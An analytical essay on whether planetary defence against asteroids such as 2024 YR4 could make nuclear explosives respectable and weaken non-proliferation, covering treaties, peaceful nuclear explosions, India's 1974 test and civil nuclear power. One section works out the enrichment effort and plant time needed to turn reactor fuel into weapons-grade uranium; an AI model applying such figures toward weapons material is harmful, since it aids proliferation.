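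After further observations in May 2025, astronomers estimated a 4 per cent chance that 2024 YR4 would strike the Moon. The collision would not hurt anyone on the Earth, but its debris could endanger satellites. *The Potential Danger to Satellites due to Ejecta* (2025) estimated a chance of about 1 per cent that the asteroid would hit the Moon and send a large share of the escaping debris towards the Earth.

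This smaller danger led to a nuclear proposal. In *Space Mission Options for Reconnaissance and Mitigation of Asteroid 2024 YR4*, Barbee, Vavrina and colleagues (2025), including scientists from American nuclear weapons laboratories, examined how a spacecraft might prevent a lunar impact. According to The Watchers, they considered deflection unworkable because a push strong enough to save the Moon might break the asteroid into large pieces that could hit it anyway. That left destroying the asteroid with a kinetic impactor or a nuclear explosion. Futurism reported that the nuclear option involved two 100-kiloton devices, each at least five times as powerful as the bombs dropped on Japan, launched between late 2029 and late 2031. A 1963 treaty bans nuclear explosions in space, and Universe Today's *Destroying Asteroid 2024 YR4 Is The Best Option* called the choice as much political as technical.

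In February 2026 astronomers observed the asteroid 2024 YR4 with the James Webb Space Telescope. NASA compared its brightness by then to that of an almond at the distance of the Moon. In *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues (2026) calculated that it will pass 22,900 kilometres from the Moon's centre, give or take 800. They also ruled out any collision with the Earth for the next hundred years. Without Webb, astronomers would have had to wait until 2028, when little time would have remained to prepare a mission. Better observation removed the case for the nuclear option within six months of that option being published, and no government had to decide on it.

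### Did anyone securitise it?

The warning network never claimed that survival was at stake or asked for exceptional measures. In its first notice, it stressed that there was "almost a 99% probability" of a safe pass, and it applied thresholds that everyone had agreed on years before. Its role resembles that of the engineer who publishes the water level in the town with the dry reservoir.

The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group was just as restrained. It met on 31 January 2025, because the asteroid might exceed 50 metres and its probability of impact had passed 1 per cent, and decided that it was too early to take immediate action. On 5 February, with the probability at 1.6 per cent, the group thought it was too soon to recommend any missions and planned to reconsider in about three months. The danger had passed by then. In the Global Challenges Foundation's *Near-Earth asteroids*, the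 director of the UN's space office, Aarti Holla-Maini, called the episode the "first real-time test of our planetary defence protocols". The protocols worked as planned, which is nearly the opposite of making an exception to the rules.

Barbee and colleagues come closer to securitisation, since they considered a nuclear explosion in space, which the ordinary rules forbid. But they presented it as an engineering option to protect satellites and lunar missions, and did not claim that humanity's survival was at stake. A specialist can evidently propose such an explosion without first persuading anyone of a mortal danger, which should worry opponents of nuclear weapons more than the alarm of early 2025.

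Some commentators wanted to use that alarm. Kendal (2026), in *Planetary Defense as the Ethico-Legal Gateway for International Space Security*, writes that the asteroid exposed the lack of a coordinated, well-funded and politically supported global strategy. Kendal sees a chance for security experts to use cosmic threats to win support for better rules in space. *Enabling Planetary Defense* (2026), for which Kendal is the corresponding author, also cites the episode as evidence that the world needs international agreements ready for immediate use. This could become a securitising move, although the proposals are for law and cooperation, which belong to normal politics.

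2024 YR4 was a mild test of Dufek's argument because the asteroid was small, the probability of impact never exceeded 3.1 per cent, and the possible impact was almost eight years away. Officials might behave differently if a 500-metre object had a 60 per cent chance of arriving in three years. Still, the episode is evidence against the idea that planetary defence needs absolute priority to function. Observatories in many countries shared data, governments received a warning, and astronomers obtained time on the most sought-after telescope in space, all without any other global concern losing priority.

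### Schmidt's alternative

Nikola Schmidt, the political scientist who edited the book containing Dufek's chapter, wants states to accept asteroids as a security threat. According to Dufek, Schmidt regards such a securitisation as potentially just. But Schmidt warns that once people accept a threat, they tend to accept the remedy that comes with it, and the most effective remedy against asteroids is currently nuclear. Schmidt therefore wants decision-makers to weigh how desirable a method is as well as how well it works. A less powerful method may be the better choice if it leaves useful equipment in space and does not create new dangers on the ground.

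Schmidt (2024), in *Responsibility to defend Earth as a core principle*, turned this into a proposed norm modelled on the Responsibility to Protect, the commitment by UN members to shield populations from mass atrocities. States able to stop an asteroid would have a moral duty to act, wherever it was going to land, and other states would have a duty to develop that ability or contribute what they could. The effort should be affordable for generations and benefit science and industry. Schmidt suggests that the UN General Assembly vote on the norm in 2029, when the asteroid Apophis, about 340 metres wide, will pass closer to the Earth than some satellites.

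The norm would be a non-binding moral commitment, which is easier for states to accept. They have been wary of anything stronger. When the UN set up the two asteroid groups, governments judged it premature to create a third that would authorise missions. Schmidt finds that the mission planning group still avoids policy questions by treating them as legal analysis. But the norm could not give planetary defence the priority that Dufek considers necessary, because any state could endorse it and then spend its money elsewhere.

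Schmidt hopes that procedures agreed in advance could prevent undesirable actions, "such as the use of nuclear explosive devices", and leave time for slower solutions such as several kinetic impactors. This is consistent with how warning time limits the choice of method. But the three duties do not exclude nuclear explosives, and the duty to act falls on whoever has the capability, which is greatest among states with nuclear weapons. One of these states could cite the norm as a reason to keep its warheads, and Schmidt would need to add an explicit restriction to prevent this.

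### The deflection dilemma

In 1994 the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro raised a different objection to preparing a defence. Anyone who can push a dangerous asteroid away from the Earth can also push a harmless one towards it. Far more asteroids pass near the Earth than hit it, so a government with this power would have many potential weapons. A natural catastrophe, however, might not occur for hundreds of thousands of years. They thought the danger of misuse could exceed the danger from nature. They favoured searching for asteroids but advised against building the means to move them before it was needed.

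*Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection*, written for the charity adviser Founders Pledge in late 2024, is a detailed reply. (SSSB stands for small solar system body.) It traces the worry back to the American space writer Dandridge Cole in the early 1960s and concludes that Sagan overstated it. Almost any new path will make an asteroid miss the Earth, but an attacker would have to hit a tiny target across millions of kilometres and probably correct the course on the way. The victim would have months to see the asteroid coming and could push it aside again. A state that already has nuclear missiles gains little from a weapon this slow, and a terrorist group could find cheaper ways to kill on a large scale. The paper accepts that the danger may grow if people settle elsewhere in the solar system.

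These points are convincing about deliberate attack, at least for this century, but they have less force against two other possibilities. A targeted country can push the asteroid aside only if it has its own deflection system, and very few countries are likely to have one. A mission launched in good faith could also go wrong. A push along the asteroid's path moves the point of impact along the corridor before moving it off the Earth, so a partly successful attempt to deflect an object like 2024 YR4 might have spared South Asia and struck Africa. Governments in the corridor would have good reason to distrust anyone who acted alone, whatever their intentions.

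The worked example also shows a drawback of Sagan and Ostro's advice. If nobody builds kinetic impactors until an asteroid is on its way, building them uses up warning time, and nuclear explosives, which several states already have, become more attractive. Waiting may reduce the long-run risk of misuse but also raise the chance that the first real deflection is nuclear.

### Ranking planetary defence against the nuclear agendas

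The table below applies Buzan and Wæver's three dimensions to each side as it stood in late 2026 and separates the two nuclear agendas that Dufek combines. The placements are inferences from the evidence above and the earlier record of both agendas.

| Dimension | Planetary defence | Anti-nuclear movement | Non-proliferation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | Humanity and the planet | Humanity | International peace and security |
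| Comprehensiveness | Niche: astronomy, space missions and civil protection | Inclusive: war, weapons tests, health and the environment | Partial: weapons, inspections and nuclear trade |
| Acceptance | Wide as a scientific risk, very limited as an emergency | A durable minority, including the more than seventy members of the prohibition treaty | Nearly all states, with deep disputes over fairness |

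Planetary defence matches the anti-nuclear movement only in level. Dufek says that it would have to be inclusive, but in practice it has not reorganised any other field of policy. Its acceptance is harder to judge. Hardly anyone disputes that asteroids hit the Earth, whereas nuclear-armed governments reject the campaigners' view of their weapons. But governments have not treated the asteroid danger as urgent, even though they agree that it exists. Both nuclear agendas therefore clearly rank above planetary defence at present, and Dufek's guess that the anti-nuclear side "may" rival it is too cautious.

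The ranking could change within weeks if astronomers found a large asteroid on a collision course. The threat would have a date and a list of countries in its path, which anti-nuclear campaigners have never been able to offer. Using a small part of their arsenals to save lives would also be much easier for the nuclear powers to accept than disarmament, and they could do it with pride. Campaigners would struggle afterwards because people would remember that the bomb had saved them. Michal Smetana, a scholar of nuclear norms, warns that even preparing for such a rescue could make nuclear weapons more respectable.

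## Could making nuclear explosives respectable weaken the non-proliferation regime?

In a 2019 chapter of the book on planetary defence that Schmidt edited, Smetana argues that developing nuclear explosives for use against asteroids would harm both the non-proliferation regime and the wider nuclear order. Smetana doubts that scientists' recommendation of these devices is as purely technical as it seems. Their support also helps to destigmatise a technology that, like a large asteroid, could destroy human civilisation.

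For undiscovered asteroids more than a kilometre wide, the chance of an impact is roughly one in 100,000 per century. A standing nuclear defence that removed this risk completely would still make people less safe if it raised the chance of an equally destructive nuclear war by more than that. If the chance of such a war were one in a hundred per century, an increase of a thousandth of that would cancel the benefit. Nobody can measure so small an effect, so this comparison does not prove Smetana right, but it shows why even a slight weakening of nuclear restraint could matter. The impact risk would be far higher if astronomers found a large asteroid on a collision course, so the comparison counts much more against preparing a nuclear defence in advance than against using one in an emergency.

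### How the damage could come about

Smetana's warning covers several possible mechanisms, and each depends on different conditions.

| Mechanism | How it would work | What would have to be true |
|---|---|---|
| A new legitimate purpose | Governments come to see a nuclear explosive as useful civil equipment | States without nuclear weapons want a device of their own and will not rely on someone else's |
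| A reason to keep or test warheads | Nuclear powers cite asteroids when others ask them to disarm or stop testing | Without this argument, they would have disarmed further or accepted stricter limits |
| A precedent for exemptions | One exception to a nuclear treaty makes the next harder to refuse | Later applicants can present their case as similar, and nobody can easily block them |
| Cover for a weapons programme | A government builds or tests a bomb and calls it a civil device | Outsiders cannot tell the difference, or find it convenient not to |
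| A weaker stigma | People who applaud a nuclear rescue object less to nuclear weapons | Approval carries over from asteroids to weapons, and disapproval is part of what restrains governments |

If making nuclear explosives respectable gave states cover for a weapons programme, it would add directly to the number of nuclear-armed states. Giving the nuclear powers a reason to keep their warheads would mainly hurt the campaign for abolition. That would affect non-proliferation only if other states grew tired of waiting for disarmament and began to reconsider their promise not to build the bomb.

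### Taboo or tradition?

In *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (2005) and *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the American political scientist Nina Tannenwald asked why no government has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, even against enemies that had none. Fear of nuclear retaliation does not fully explain this, because the United States accepted defeat in Vietnam without using the bomb. Tannenwald's explanation is a taboo, a widespread belief that using nuclear weapons first is wrong, which can constrain even leaders who do not share it. In 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that the taboo would somehow have to be destroyed. Tannenwald credits the anti-nuclear movement and states without nuclear weapons with building it. Soviet propaganda against the bomb also helped, at a time when the United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union.

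T. V. Paul, in *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009), accepts the record of restraint but calls it a tradition rather than a taboo. A true taboo would make nuclear use unthinkable, but the nuclear powers plan for it, threaten it and mostly refuse to rule out using the weapons first. Paul argues that leaders hold back because the weapons' effects are appalling and because they want to protect their reputations and avoid setting a precedent. They could abandon the tradition if their interests changed enough.

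Which of these accounts is right affects how worried one should be about using nuclear explosives against asteroids. If people recoil from any nuclear explosion, celebrating one that saves a city could weaken that aversion. But if leaders mainly fear the consequences of using the bomb in war, an explosion in deep space that kills nobody gives them little reason to become more willing to use it.

But neither account is mainly about acquiring nuclear weapons. A government can regard nuclear attack as abhorrent and still build a weapon to deter its neighbours. Even proof that asteroid defence had weakened the taboo on using nuclear weapons would not show whether it had helped them spread.

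### Survey experiments on nuclear use

Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested the nuclear taboo among Americans in *Atomic Aversion* (2013). Respondents read an invented news story in which al-Qaeda was building a nuclear bomb in Syria and the United States could attack the site with conventional or nuclear missiles. The researchers kept civilian deaths the same and varied the chance of success. About 19 per cent of respondents preferred the nuclear strike when both kinds of missile had a 90 per cent chance of destroying the site, but about 51 per cent did when the conventional missiles had only a 45 per cent chance. Those who opposed nuclear use seemed to worry chiefly that it would set a precedent for attacks on the United States or its allies, which looks more like Paul's tradition than Tannenwald's taboo.

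The survey in Sagan and Valentino's *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017) described a hypothetical war that Iran had started by attacking an American ship. The president could continue an invasion that would kill 20,000 American soldiers or try to force a surrender by dropping a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city. About 56 per cent of respondents preferred the bomb when it would kill 100,000 civilians, and about 48 per cent preferred it when it would kill two million.

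Later work has qualified these results but not overturned them. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery repeated part of the Iran experiment in *The Stopping Power of Norms* (2020) and found less support for bombing the city when they prompted people to think about the laws of war. In *Kettles of Hawks* (2022), Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino extended the research to Britain, France and Israel, where respondents were also more willing to choose a nuclear strike when it worked better than a conventional one.

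All these experiments measure attitudes to nuclear use in war by a country that already has the weapons. They do not show whether approval of a civil explosion would carry over to a military one. Researchers could test this by giving half their respondents a story about a successful nuclear deflection of an asteroid, then asking everyone about the site in Syria. The existing results suggest that the public's aversion to the bomb is already weak when using it offers a military advantage, so asteroid defence may damage the taboo less than Smetana fears. But surveys of the public are only indirect evidence about leaders, who have to face the consequences of their choice.

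### Peaceful nuclear explosions

Governments have tried to make nuclear explosions respectable before. In 1957 the United States began Project Plowshare to find civil uses for them, such as digging harbours and releasing natural gas. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, hoped the project would also make world opinion more favourable to developing and testing weapons. In 1962 a 104-kiloton explosion in Nevada dug a crater almost 400 metres wide. Soviet engineers used nuclear explosions to create a reservoir in Kazakhstan and to put out burning gas wells. According to Green's *Planetary Defense*, a study of the law on using nuclear weapons against asteroids, the United States carried out 27 peaceful nuclear explosions between 1961 and 1973, and the Soviet Union carried out 122 between 1965 and 1988.

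Strauss tried to destigmatise nuclear explosives and seems to have failed. In Tannenwald's history, the taboo grew stronger over the same decades. Green finds that civil explosions became politically unacceptable in the 1970s and 1980s because people feared contamination and secret weapons work, so the bomb's bad reputation had spread to civil devices. But Plowshare also had practical problems, since the gas it released was radioactive and no company sold it. A successful rescue from an asteroid would do much more to improve the reputation of nuclear explosives, so Plowshare's failure is only moderate evidence that they cannot become respectable.

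In the 1960s, many governments expected civil nuclear explosions to be valuable, and the NPT's negotiators had to take this into account. The treaty denies non-nuclear-weapon states even civil devices, so Article V promises them the benefits of peaceful explosions carried out by the nuclear powers, at a price that excludes research and development costs. This arrangement offered states the civil benefits without possession of the device, but nobody ever used it, partly because the demand disappeared. Transcend Media Service's *Should Nuclear Devices Be Used to Stop Asteroids?* says that non-nuclear methods can do the same construction and extraction work, so those industries do not ask for nuclear devices. Asteroid defence is the only field where nuclear devices still look like the best option.

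Argentina and Brazil, then outside the NPT, claimed a right to carry out peaceful nuclear explosions until the early 1990s, when they gave it up in an agreement recognising that civil and military devices could not be technically distinguished. South Africa's government later said that the country had begun studying peaceful explosions in 1971. South Africa went on to build six bombs, which it dismantled before joining the NPT in 1991.

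### India's explosion in 1974

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a plutonium device beneath the Rajasthan desert and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. Canada had supplied the research reactor that produced the plutonium, the United States had supplied the reactor's heavy water, and both had understood that India would use their help only for peaceful purposes. India had not joined the NPT and could say it was doing what the superpowers had done dozens of times. Few governments accepted this argument. In 1997 Raja Ramanna, who had led the project, said the device had been a bomb.

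After India's 1974 nuclear explosion, which India called peaceful, Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, supplier states created the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and Congress tightened American export law in 1978. These responses left parts of the non-proliferation regime stronger than before. Yet the peaceful label probably helped India somewhat. The United States reacted mildly in public in 1974 but imposed broad sanctions after India's openly military tests in 1998. American law had become stricter in the meantime, so the label cannot explain the whole difference.

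India would probably have tested even without claiming a civil purpose, since no treaty prevented it from exploding a device underground. The civil purpose gave India a respectable way to describe the test and gave other governments a reason not to quarrel over it, but it did not create India's nuclear ambition.

The superpowers had meanwhile found that they could not separate civil from military explosions even in their dealings with each other. In 1974 they limited underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, and in 1976 they had to set the same limit for individual peaceful explosions so that neither side could use one to test a larger weapon. In 1995 the United States told the NPT's members that it regarded peaceful explosions as "indistinguishable from military tests".

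### The comprehensive test ban and China's asteroid argument

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans nuclear test explosions and "any other nuclear explosion", for any purpose and in any place. China, the last important defender of peaceful explosions, had wanted to exempt them. Green reports that China also said that year that it had to continue underground testing to be ready for an asteroid. Other governments dismissed this as a cover for military work.

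China accepted a compromise and signed the treaty in September 1996. Ten years after the treaty comes into force, its members may consider permitting peaceful underground explosions if one of them asks. They would have to agree by consensus and then amend the treaty in a way that ruled out any military benefit. The clause does not cover explosions in space. In 2000, the members of the NPT decided to interpret its Article V in light of the new treaty, which in practice ended the earlier allowance for civil explosions.

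The asteroid argument has thus already been tried as cover for weapons testing. It failed, but at a time when China was under heavy pressure to stop testing and no asteroid threatened Earth. The treaty is also still not in force because several countries that must ratify it, including the United States, have not done so.

### The law on a nuclear explosion in space

No treaty deals specifically with asteroids, so lawyers have to apply rules written for the arms race. The table shows the most likely reading of each rule.

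| Treaty | Emergency mission launched from Earth | Device kept ready in space | Nuclear-armed states not bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Bans the explosion | Bans the explosion but not the storage | China, France, North Korea |
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | Permits a direct flight | Bans it | None |
| NPT, 1968 | Permits it for the five recognised powers only | Same | India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan |
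| Comprehensive test ban, 1996 | Bans the explosion | Bans the explosion but not the storage | All, until it comes into force |
| Prohibition treaty, 2017 | Bans it | Bans it | All |

The biggest obstacle is the 1963 treaty, which prohibits any nuclear explosion in outer space at a place under a member's "jurisdiction or control". Some lawyers have argued that no state has jurisdiction over an asteroid. Green answers that a state keeps jurisdiction over the spacecraft carrying the device. *Enabling Planetary Defense* accepts that the plain wording bans the mission but sees some room to argue otherwise, because the treaty was meant to protect the human environment from radioactivity and an asteroid might be far from it. The drafting history counts against this reading. According to Green, the negotiators included the words "any other nuclear explosion" so that nobody could escape the ban by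 claiming a peaceful purpose.

The Outer Space Treaty forbids states to place nuclear weapons in Earth orbit, install them on celestial bodies or station them in space. A rocket that flew straight to an asteroid would do none of these things. *Exoatmospheric Plowshares* (Koplow, 2019) shows that a more complicated mission might easily do one of them. Drilling a hole in the asteroid and lowering the device into it looks like installing it. If a spacecraft carried the device alongside the asteroid, waiting to see whether a gentler method worked, that might count as stationing it in space.

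These limits apply only if the device is a weapon. Another lawyer, John Kunich, argued in 1997 that this depends on how it is used, since the rock that killed Goliath became a weapon only when David threw it. Green replies that a gun remains a weapon even when someone uses it as a paperweight. Koplow agrees with Green and adds that every existing nuclear explosive began as a weapon. If a peaceful label were enough, any government could keep bombs in orbit and say they were for asteroids. Green and Koplow are right to resist the label, given that India called its 1974 nuclear test a peaceful explosion.

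The NPT would complicate an international planetary defense mission. Koplow (2024), in *Planetary Defense*, an article for the Arms Control Association, notes that the treaty bars a nuclear power from giving a partner a nuclear explosive or control over one. Treaties creating nuclear-weapon-free zones go further. The Latin American one forbids its members to encourage the use of nuclear weapons, which might prevent a threatened country from even asking another country to use a nuclear explosive to protect it. The 2017 prohibition treaty likewise forbids its members to encourage anyone to do what it bans.

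Green and Koplow differ over what to do about these rules. Koplow proposes that the UN Security Council pass a binding resolution that overrides the other treaties, and has drafted one. The draft covers a global catastrophe that is certain to happen, a threat that is less certain or only regional, and the much earlier stage at which a country might want to develop and test a device. In the 2024 article, Koplow points out that the Council could specify the states involved, the number of devices and the time allowed, whereas a treaty amendment would remain in force after the asteroid had gone.

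Green thinks the Security Council probably has the power to authorise a single mission but finds the legal position uncertain. The Council would first have to declare the asteroid a threat to the peace, which it has largely avoided doing for natural disasters or climate change. This declaration would be a securitising move with immediate legal force, unlike the usual claims about global threats. Any of the five permanent members could also veto the resolution if it suspected a military purpose.

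Green would rather negotiate a permanent but narrow exception now, while no asteroid is coming. It would allow only a launch from Earth against a large asteroid that astronomers had confirmed was on a collision course. Qualified majorities of independent experts and of member states would both have to approve. Testing a device in space or keeping one there would remain illegal.

Koplow's solution is quicker to adopt because it needs only 15 governments, but it favours the five recognised nuclear powers. Green's gives other states a say but requires a negotiation that he admits might never succeed. Green's is the better safeguard for non-proliferation, mainly because it settles the conditions before anyone can use an approaching asteroid as an argument, but Koplow's is more likely to be available in time.

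A government might also act without permission. It could leave the 1963 treaty with three months' notice by declaring that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. Or it could plead necessity, a rule of international law that excuses a breach if nothing else can avert a grave and imminent peril. Green finds this promising because it would not excuse testing or storing devices in advance, while Koplow doubts that it fully applies. Green also quotes a Russian space institute as saying that if an asteroid threatened serious damage, any ban "would naturally be lifted".

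### Could a narrow exception leave the norm intact?

One reply to Smetana is that the world already has about 12,000 nuclear warheads. An asteroid mission might need only one or a few of them, so no other country would have to build a bomb. This is a strong answer to the fear that asteroid defence would give new states a reason to acquire nuclear weapons, provided that those states trust the existing owners to act for them. Some might not, especially if they were at risk themselves. The possible impact path of asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed Africa and South Asia, where most countries have no nuclear weapons and would have to rely on others for a nuclear mission.

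Asteroid defence strengthens the case for keeping warheads. Koplow cites a report that the US Department of Energy had kept some nuclear weapons due for destruction as an "irreplaceable national asset" for possible use against asteroids. Koplow also finds that opponents of nuclear abolition already cite asteroid defence. But the argument supports keeping only a handful of devices, not thousands, and deterrence explains the size of the arsenals much better. Any nuclear power would be very unlikely to disarm even if astronomers ruled out every dangerous asteroid.

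Testing is a more serious matter because engineers have a real reason to want it. An untested device might fail when it was needed, and Koplow accepts that it would be best to gain some practical experience with the technique before relying on it. Schmidt told Radio Prague International (*Czech planetary defence lead Nikola Schmidt*) that some people within NASA want a mission to try a nuclear weapon on an asteroid, although in 2024 Koplow knew of no plans for one. But a test would break the 1963 treaty or require an exemption from it, and the asteroid it prepared for might not arrive for thousands of years.

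Some advocates would go well beyond a narrow exception. Global Security Review's *Nuclear Devices in Space* imagines rival powers competing to develop the best nuclear systems for deflecting asteroids, and treats deflection as one kind of civil engineering in space. Once a treaty allowed nuclear explosions for engineering, governments could propose a series of further uses, such as mining or excavation, each similar to the one before.

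*Enabling Planetary Defense* discusses the risk of a "Trojan horse", a weapon disguised as an asteroid device, and considers whether engineers could design an explosive that would detonate only against an asteroid. Koplow had already explained that this is difficult because even a device without the shielding to survive re-entry could destroy satellites, or explode high above a country and damage its electronics. Engineers might restrict the trigger, but the state that built the device could presumably remove the restriction.

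Smetana concludes by looking for a pragmatic middle ground between the advocates of nuclear devices and their critics. Green proposes a detailed compromise of this kind, accepting emergency use but rejecting nearly all nuclear preparation. In a letter replying to Koplow, Faulkner adds a practical argument against preparing now. Nobody can deflect an asteroid before finding it and determining its size and orbit, so Faulkner considers it premature to plan and test deflection. This argument goes too far for non-nuclear methods, which need years of development, but it is sound for nuclear ones, because the explosives already exist.

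### Which dangers the record supports

The fear with the most historical support is that governments will use a civil purpose as cover for a weapons programme. India and South Africa did this, but outside the NPT, which almost every country without nuclear weapons has since joined. A member without nuclear weapons would have to leave the treaty before acquiring its own asteroid device, and leaving would alarm the governments it hoped to deceive. The countries best placed to use asteroids as an excuse are now those that already have nuclear weapons and want to test them, as China did in 1996.

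The danger of a precedent depends largely on who decides that an exception applies. In 1974 India alone judged whether its nuclear test was peaceful. The comprehensive test ban would leave that decision to all its members, and a government could hardly cite their refusal as a precedent. But collective approval is not a complete safeguard. The Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India by consensus in 2008, which made it harder to object when China sold reactors to Pakistan.

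Of the ways asteroid defence could weaken the non-proliferation regime, eroding the stigma on nuclear weapons has the least evidence behind it. Project Plowshare, the US programme for peaceful nuclear explosions, did not erode that stigma, and the survey experiments did not test for this effect. Deflecting an asteroid with a nuclear explosive while billions of people watched might have a much larger effect, but by then the alternative would be to let the asteroid hit. The avoidable harm would come from what governments do beforehand. If a nuclear power unilaterally tested an asteroid device in space, the others would have a reason to resume testing, perhaps centuries before anyone needed the device.

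## Does promoting nuclear power for climate and energy reasons weaken non-proliferation?

Nuclear power has had a bad reputation, especially since the accidents at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, and many governments are now trying to improve it. The NPT allows all its members to have power reactors, unlike nuclear explosives, and hundreds are already running. They therefore provide far more evidence than asteroid defence does on whether making a nuclear technology respectable helps weapons to spread. Reactors that run on imported fuel seem to have added little to that risk. Plants that enrich uranium or reprocess used fuel add much more, and in July 2026 the United States agreed to study the case for enrichment in Saudi Arabia.

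### Has climate change become a macrosecuritisation?

Many people have tried to make climate change a security issue. The UN Security Council first debated it in 2007, at Britain's request, and small island states have told the Council that rising seas threaten their existence. In December 2021 Ireland and Niger proposed a resolution to make climate a regular part of the Council's work on conflict. Twelve of the fifteen members voted for it, India voted against and China abstained, but Russia vetoed it. Even if adopted, the resolution would not have required any country to cut emissions. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each government sets its own target and faces no penalty for missing it.

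Most governments accept that climate change is a serious danger but not that it justifies emergency measures, so Buzan and Wæver's 2009 classification of it as at most a weak macrosecuritisation still looks right. Advocates of climate action try to reorganise energy, trade and even defence policy around climate change, but governments have mostly not subordinated those policies to that aim.

Nuclear power produces very little carbon dioxide, yet Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023, when it still got about a quarter of its electricity from coal, and Taiwan closed its last one in May 2025. A government that saw emissions as a mortal emergency would be unlikely to shut working reactors before its coal plants. Opponents of nuclear power reply that wind and solar power cut emissions faster and more cheaply, so closing a reactor does not prove indifference to the climate.

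### How much of the revival is real?

At the COP28 climate conference in Dubai in December 2023, 22 governments pledged to work towards tripling the world's nuclear capacity between 2020 and 2050. By November 2025, 33 governments had joined the pledge. In June 2025 the World Bank ended its long refusal to finance nuclear power. It had made only one loan for a nuclear plant, to Italy in 1959. This change may matter more to non-proliferation than the pledge, because many of the Bank's borrowers have never had a reactor.

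In May 2025 President Donald Trump signed four executive orders meant to raise American nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts to 400 by 2050 and to have ten large reactors under construction by 2030. On his first day back in office that January, he had declared a national energy emergency and ordered the country's withdrawal from the Paris Agreement. One of the May orders presents advanced reactors as a source of power for military bases and AI data centres, and directs officials to seek at least twenty new nuclear cooperation agreements with other countries. The American part of the nuclear revival therefore rests on an appeal to national security, with the nation as its referent object, rather than on climate change.

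Technology companies have added to the demand. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of the world's total, and expected this to more than double by 2030. Microsoft agreed in 2024 to buy twenty years of power from a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania that had closed in 2019. Google and Amazon signed agreements with developers of small reactors, most of which would not produce power until the 2030s.

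Construction lags well behind the announcements. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) counted 417 operating reactors at the end of 2024, with a capacity of 377 gigawatts, and about 60 under construction, nearly half of them in China. Meeting the pledge to triple 2020 capacity would take almost 1,200 gigawatts, which is more than even the high end of the agency's 2025 projections of 561 to 992 gigawatts by 2050. Almost all the reactors begun since 2020 are in China or come from Russian suppliers, and the United States had no large power reactor under construction when Trump signed his orders. Any effect of new reactors on proliferation therefore lies mostly in the future, but exporters can change the conditions they set for their customers much sooner.

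### How close is reactor fuel to bomb material?

Producing the nuclear material is by far the hardest stage of building a bomb, as the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann explains in a 2008 dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*. A plant that makes nuclear fuel can also make this material.

About seven in every thousand atoms of natural uranium are uranium-235, the kind that readily sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, and weapons designers prefer about 90 per cent. Enrichment raises the share by removing other atoms. For every thousand atoms of natural uranium, a plant has to remove about 860 to reach 5 per cent. Removing about 132 more brings the share to 90 per cent, so most of the removal needed for a weapon is already done by the time the uranium can fuel a power station.

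Engineers measure the effort of enriching uranium in separative work units (SWU). A kilogram of uranium has a value V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x)), where x is the share of uranium-235. The effort is the total value of the product and the waste minus the total value of the starting material. The table applies this formula to 25 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 per cent, roughly enough for a simple bomb, assuming that the waste contains 0.3 per cent uranium-235.

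| Starting material | Amount needed | Effort still to do | Share of the total effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium (0.7 per cent) | 5,460 kg | 4,820 SWU | 100 per cent |
| Ordinary reactor fuel (5 per cent) | 477 kg | 1,390 SWU | 29 per cent |
| Higher-enriched fuel (20 per cent) | 114 kg | 460 SWU | 10 per cent |

Enriching uranium to 5 per cent takes about 71 per cent of the work needed to make bomb material. The size of the plant matters even more. A large reactor uses about 20 tonnes of fuel a year, which takes some 144,000 separative work units (SWU) to enrich to 5 per cent. A plant with that annual capacity makes 477 kilograms of fuel in nine days and could in principle turn it into bomb material in less than four more. It would need extra time to rearrange its centrifuges, and inspectors would probably notice, but a 5 per cent limit gives little protection if a government decides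 to ignore it.

Several designs for small advanced reactors need uranium fuel enriched to between 5 and 20 per cent. This fuel allows a smaller core or longer periods between refuellings, but uranium at 20 per cent needs only a tenth of the total enrichment work to reach the weapons-grade level of 90 per cent. Faulkner adds that a bomb can be made with uranium enriched to less than 90 per cent. If these reactors sell widely, more countries will have a civil reason to want such fuel, and perhaps to make it.

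The other route to a bomb is plutonium, which forms in the fuel of every uranium reactor. Fuhrmann's dissertation counts twenty countries that had reprocessed plutonium or tried to build a plant to do so. But a country with only reactors and imported fuel cannot enrich uranium or separate plutonium. It would have to build a plant in secret or buy one, and exporters have been much less willing to sell them since India's nuclear explosion in 1974.

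### Fuhrmann and Miller on whether civil programmes lead to weapons

*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) analysed data on more than 2,000 bilateral civil nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. In statistical tests, countries that received civil nuclear help were more likely to begin a weapons programme and more likely to complete a bomb, especially if they also faced a security threat. Case studies of India and Pakistan supported the result. The link extended to help most people consider harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor, and Fuhrmann concluded that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist.

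The proposed explanation is that civil nuclear assistance teaches people to handle radioactive materials and run reactors, skills that a weapons programme also needs. It may also make leaders want a bomb, since those who find that they could build one are tempted to try. The dissertation gives the example of South Africa, where American assistance helped scientists make progress in the 1960s and policy-makers later attributed the weapons programme to a "technological can-do mentality". But South Africa was also increasingly isolated and feared the Cuban forces in neighbouring Angola, so it is hard to tell how much its technical ability, rather than these security concerns, led it to seek a bomb.

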